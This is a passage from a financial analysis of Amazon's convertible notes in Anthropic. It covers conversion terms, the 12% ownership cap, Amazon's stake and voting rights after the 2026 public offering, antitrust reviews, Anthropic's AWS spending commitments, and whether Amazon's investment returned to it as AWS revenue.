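Until the S-1, outsiders could only guess what triggered conversion. The early 2025 conversion came while Anthropic was raising money, and the early 2026 conversion came close to a February 2026 round that valued the company at $380 billion (Fortune, 2026). This timing suggests that large funding rounds trigger conversion. The Wall Street Journal's report on the November 2024 note supports the same inference, but applying it to the March 2024 note is still a guess.

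A limit on Amazon's ownership probably explains why only part of the notes converted each time, which a funding round would not explain. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. When Anthropic issues shares to other investors, Amazon's percentage falls and more of its notes can convert. If the limit already applied in early 2025, it would account for both partial conversions.

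At the public offering, notes converted into 293 million shares. Amazon chose not to waive the limit, so the rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as far as the limit allows. According to Cape Fear Advisors, these notes convert at the lowest of the existing conversion price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. In practice, Amazon will receive a fixed number of shares unless Anthropic's stock falls to a few dollars, in which case it will receive more.

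### Repayment and interest

If any rollover notes have not converted by maturity, Anthropic repays them in cash. At the average conversion price of $3.37, Amazon would then get back its principal but give up shares worth almost 25 times as much at the offering price. Amazon could presumably avoid this by waiving the limit.

The interest rate is the least clear of the missing terms. The notes had $6.2 billion of principal at the time of the offering, but the notes Amazon held in March 2026 had cost about $5.9 billion. Anthropic may have added interest to the principal instead of paying it in cash, though rounding or another adjustment could also explain part of the gap. The 9% rate in Rijo's headline applies to notes that the chipmaker Broadcom accepts in place of rent, so it doesn't indicate the rate on Amazon's notes.

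Anthropic reports the notes as debt at their current fair value, so any rise in that value, including from the conversion right, counts as an expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion. Of that, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, including those held by other investors.

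Before the offering, Amazon carried its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### Ownership, votes and influence

The final prospectus gave the first full account of Amazon's ownership. The table uses the share counts reported by Cape Fear Advisors, which do not include the extra shares the banks later bought.

| Amazon's position after the offering | Shares (millions) | Share of Anthropic |
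|---|---|---|
| Shares from preferred stock | 1,643.7 | 12.4% |
| Shares from notes converted at the offering | 292.8 | 2.2% |
| Total held | 1,936.5 | 14.6% |
| Total if all the rollover notes converted | 3,484.1 | 23.6% |

The extra shares reduce the 14.6% to about 14.5%. The total also includes preferred stock that Amazon bought for $10 billion in 2026, so it does not measure what Amazon received from the first two notes alone.

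Amazon holds more than 12% of Anthropic's 13.2 billion outstanding shares, even though its notes can convert only up to 12%. The limit probably uses a broader count that includes some of the shares Anthropic may still have to issue to employees and others, which would lower Amazon's percentage.

All of Amazon's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Two other groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters through a company they set up.

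Competition authorities took an interest in the partnership because a company can have influence without votes. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at it in 2024 and decided in September that it did not qualify for investigation as a merger. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the two companies did not together reach a 25% share of supply in the UK. Failing these size tests was enough to end the case whatever rights Amazon had, so the decision is weak evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

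*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The FTC used its power to demand documents from the companies. Its staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity that varied between the deals. Because these findings cover three partnerships, they add only general information to Amazon's disclosures and do not establish which rights came with the March 2024 note.

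In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It warns that they may put their own computing needs first. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its inquiry, said in November 2026 that the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

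### Anthropic's spending on AWS

The investment and the cloud contract were part of the same deal from the start. Fortune reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had agreed, as part of the deal, to use AWS data centers. Amazon did not disclose an amount for the cloud contract in its filing. On the results call a month after Fortune's report, chief executive Andy Jassy put AWS's AI sales at several billion dollars a year but did not break them down by customer (*Earnings Call Transcript*, Amazon, 2024).

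In its 2025 10-Q, Amazon reported that customers with contracts of more than a year had committed to about $189 billion of future services, mainly from AWS. That total may include Anthropic's commitments, but Amazon did not break it down by customer.

The S-1 finally disclosed the size of Anthropic's AWS commitment, which is at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Anthropic must pay this even if it does not use the services. Its commitment to Google is larger, at about $121.3 billion, and runs for a shorter period. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion, of which the AWS contract makes up about 12%.

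None of this shows what Anthropic spent in early 2024. The contract covers a later decade, and by the time it began Anthropic was much larger, with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A minimum commitment also differs from revenue, which AWS mostly records as customers use its services.

### Whether Amazon's money came back as revenue

Critics of such partnerships object that a cloud company can invest in an AI developer, get the money back when the developer pays to use its servers, and report those payments as sales. The cloud company's growth then looks like the result of independent demand, when the company has partly paid for it. The FTC staff report supports the factual part of this objection, since staff found that the partnerships required the AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

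Amazon reported $25.0 billion in AWS sales for the first quarter of 2024, and Anthropic's spending of the money from Amazon's notes could have made up at most 5% of that. Reaching 5% would have required Anthropic to spend on AWS, in that one quarter, all of the $1.25 billion it had received from the first note about six months earlier, which is very unlikely. The second note came too late in the quarter to matter.

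The effect on growth could have been larger. AWS's sales rose 17% from a year earlier, or about $3.7 billion, so in the same extreme case Anthropic's spending would have equaled a third of the increase. The real share was probably much smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the filing because it doesn't include Anthropic's actual spending.

The main reply to the objection is that Amazon made two separate transactions. It bought notes that gave it a claim on Anthropic, and it then sold Anthropic computing services, which cost money to provide. If both prices were fair, Amazon would have earned the same revenue from Anthropic had another investor supplied the cash.

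The reply depends on those prices. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for a developer's note worth $80, and in return the developer pays $100 for services that normally cost $80. The cloud company has overstated its sales by $20 and hidden a $20 loss in the note. US accounting rules are meant to prevent this by treating whatever a seller pays a customer above the value of what it gets in return as a discount on sales. There is little sign that Amazon overpaid for the notes. Their estimated gain in early 2024 and their low conversion price both suggest that it did not.

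But even if the prices were fair, Anthropic might have bought less from AWS without the investment. Amazon may have gained a customer by offering capital that a rival cloud company did not, in which case the sales are real but partly result from the investment. Readers cannot determine this from the 10-Q because Amazon did not publish the terms that connected the two contracts.

By 2026, a smaller share of the money was going from Amazon to Anthropic and back. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, about 16% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS. Most of the rest will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came from sales on the cloud companies' marketplaces, and those companies keep a fee.

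The newer funding, however, is harder to separate from the cloud business. At the end of June, Amazon had another $15 billion available for Anthropic under a financing facility. According to Rijo, Amazon releases the money when Anthropic meets milestones that Anthropic measures in units of computing capacity, and Anthropic blacked out the number of units in the published contract.
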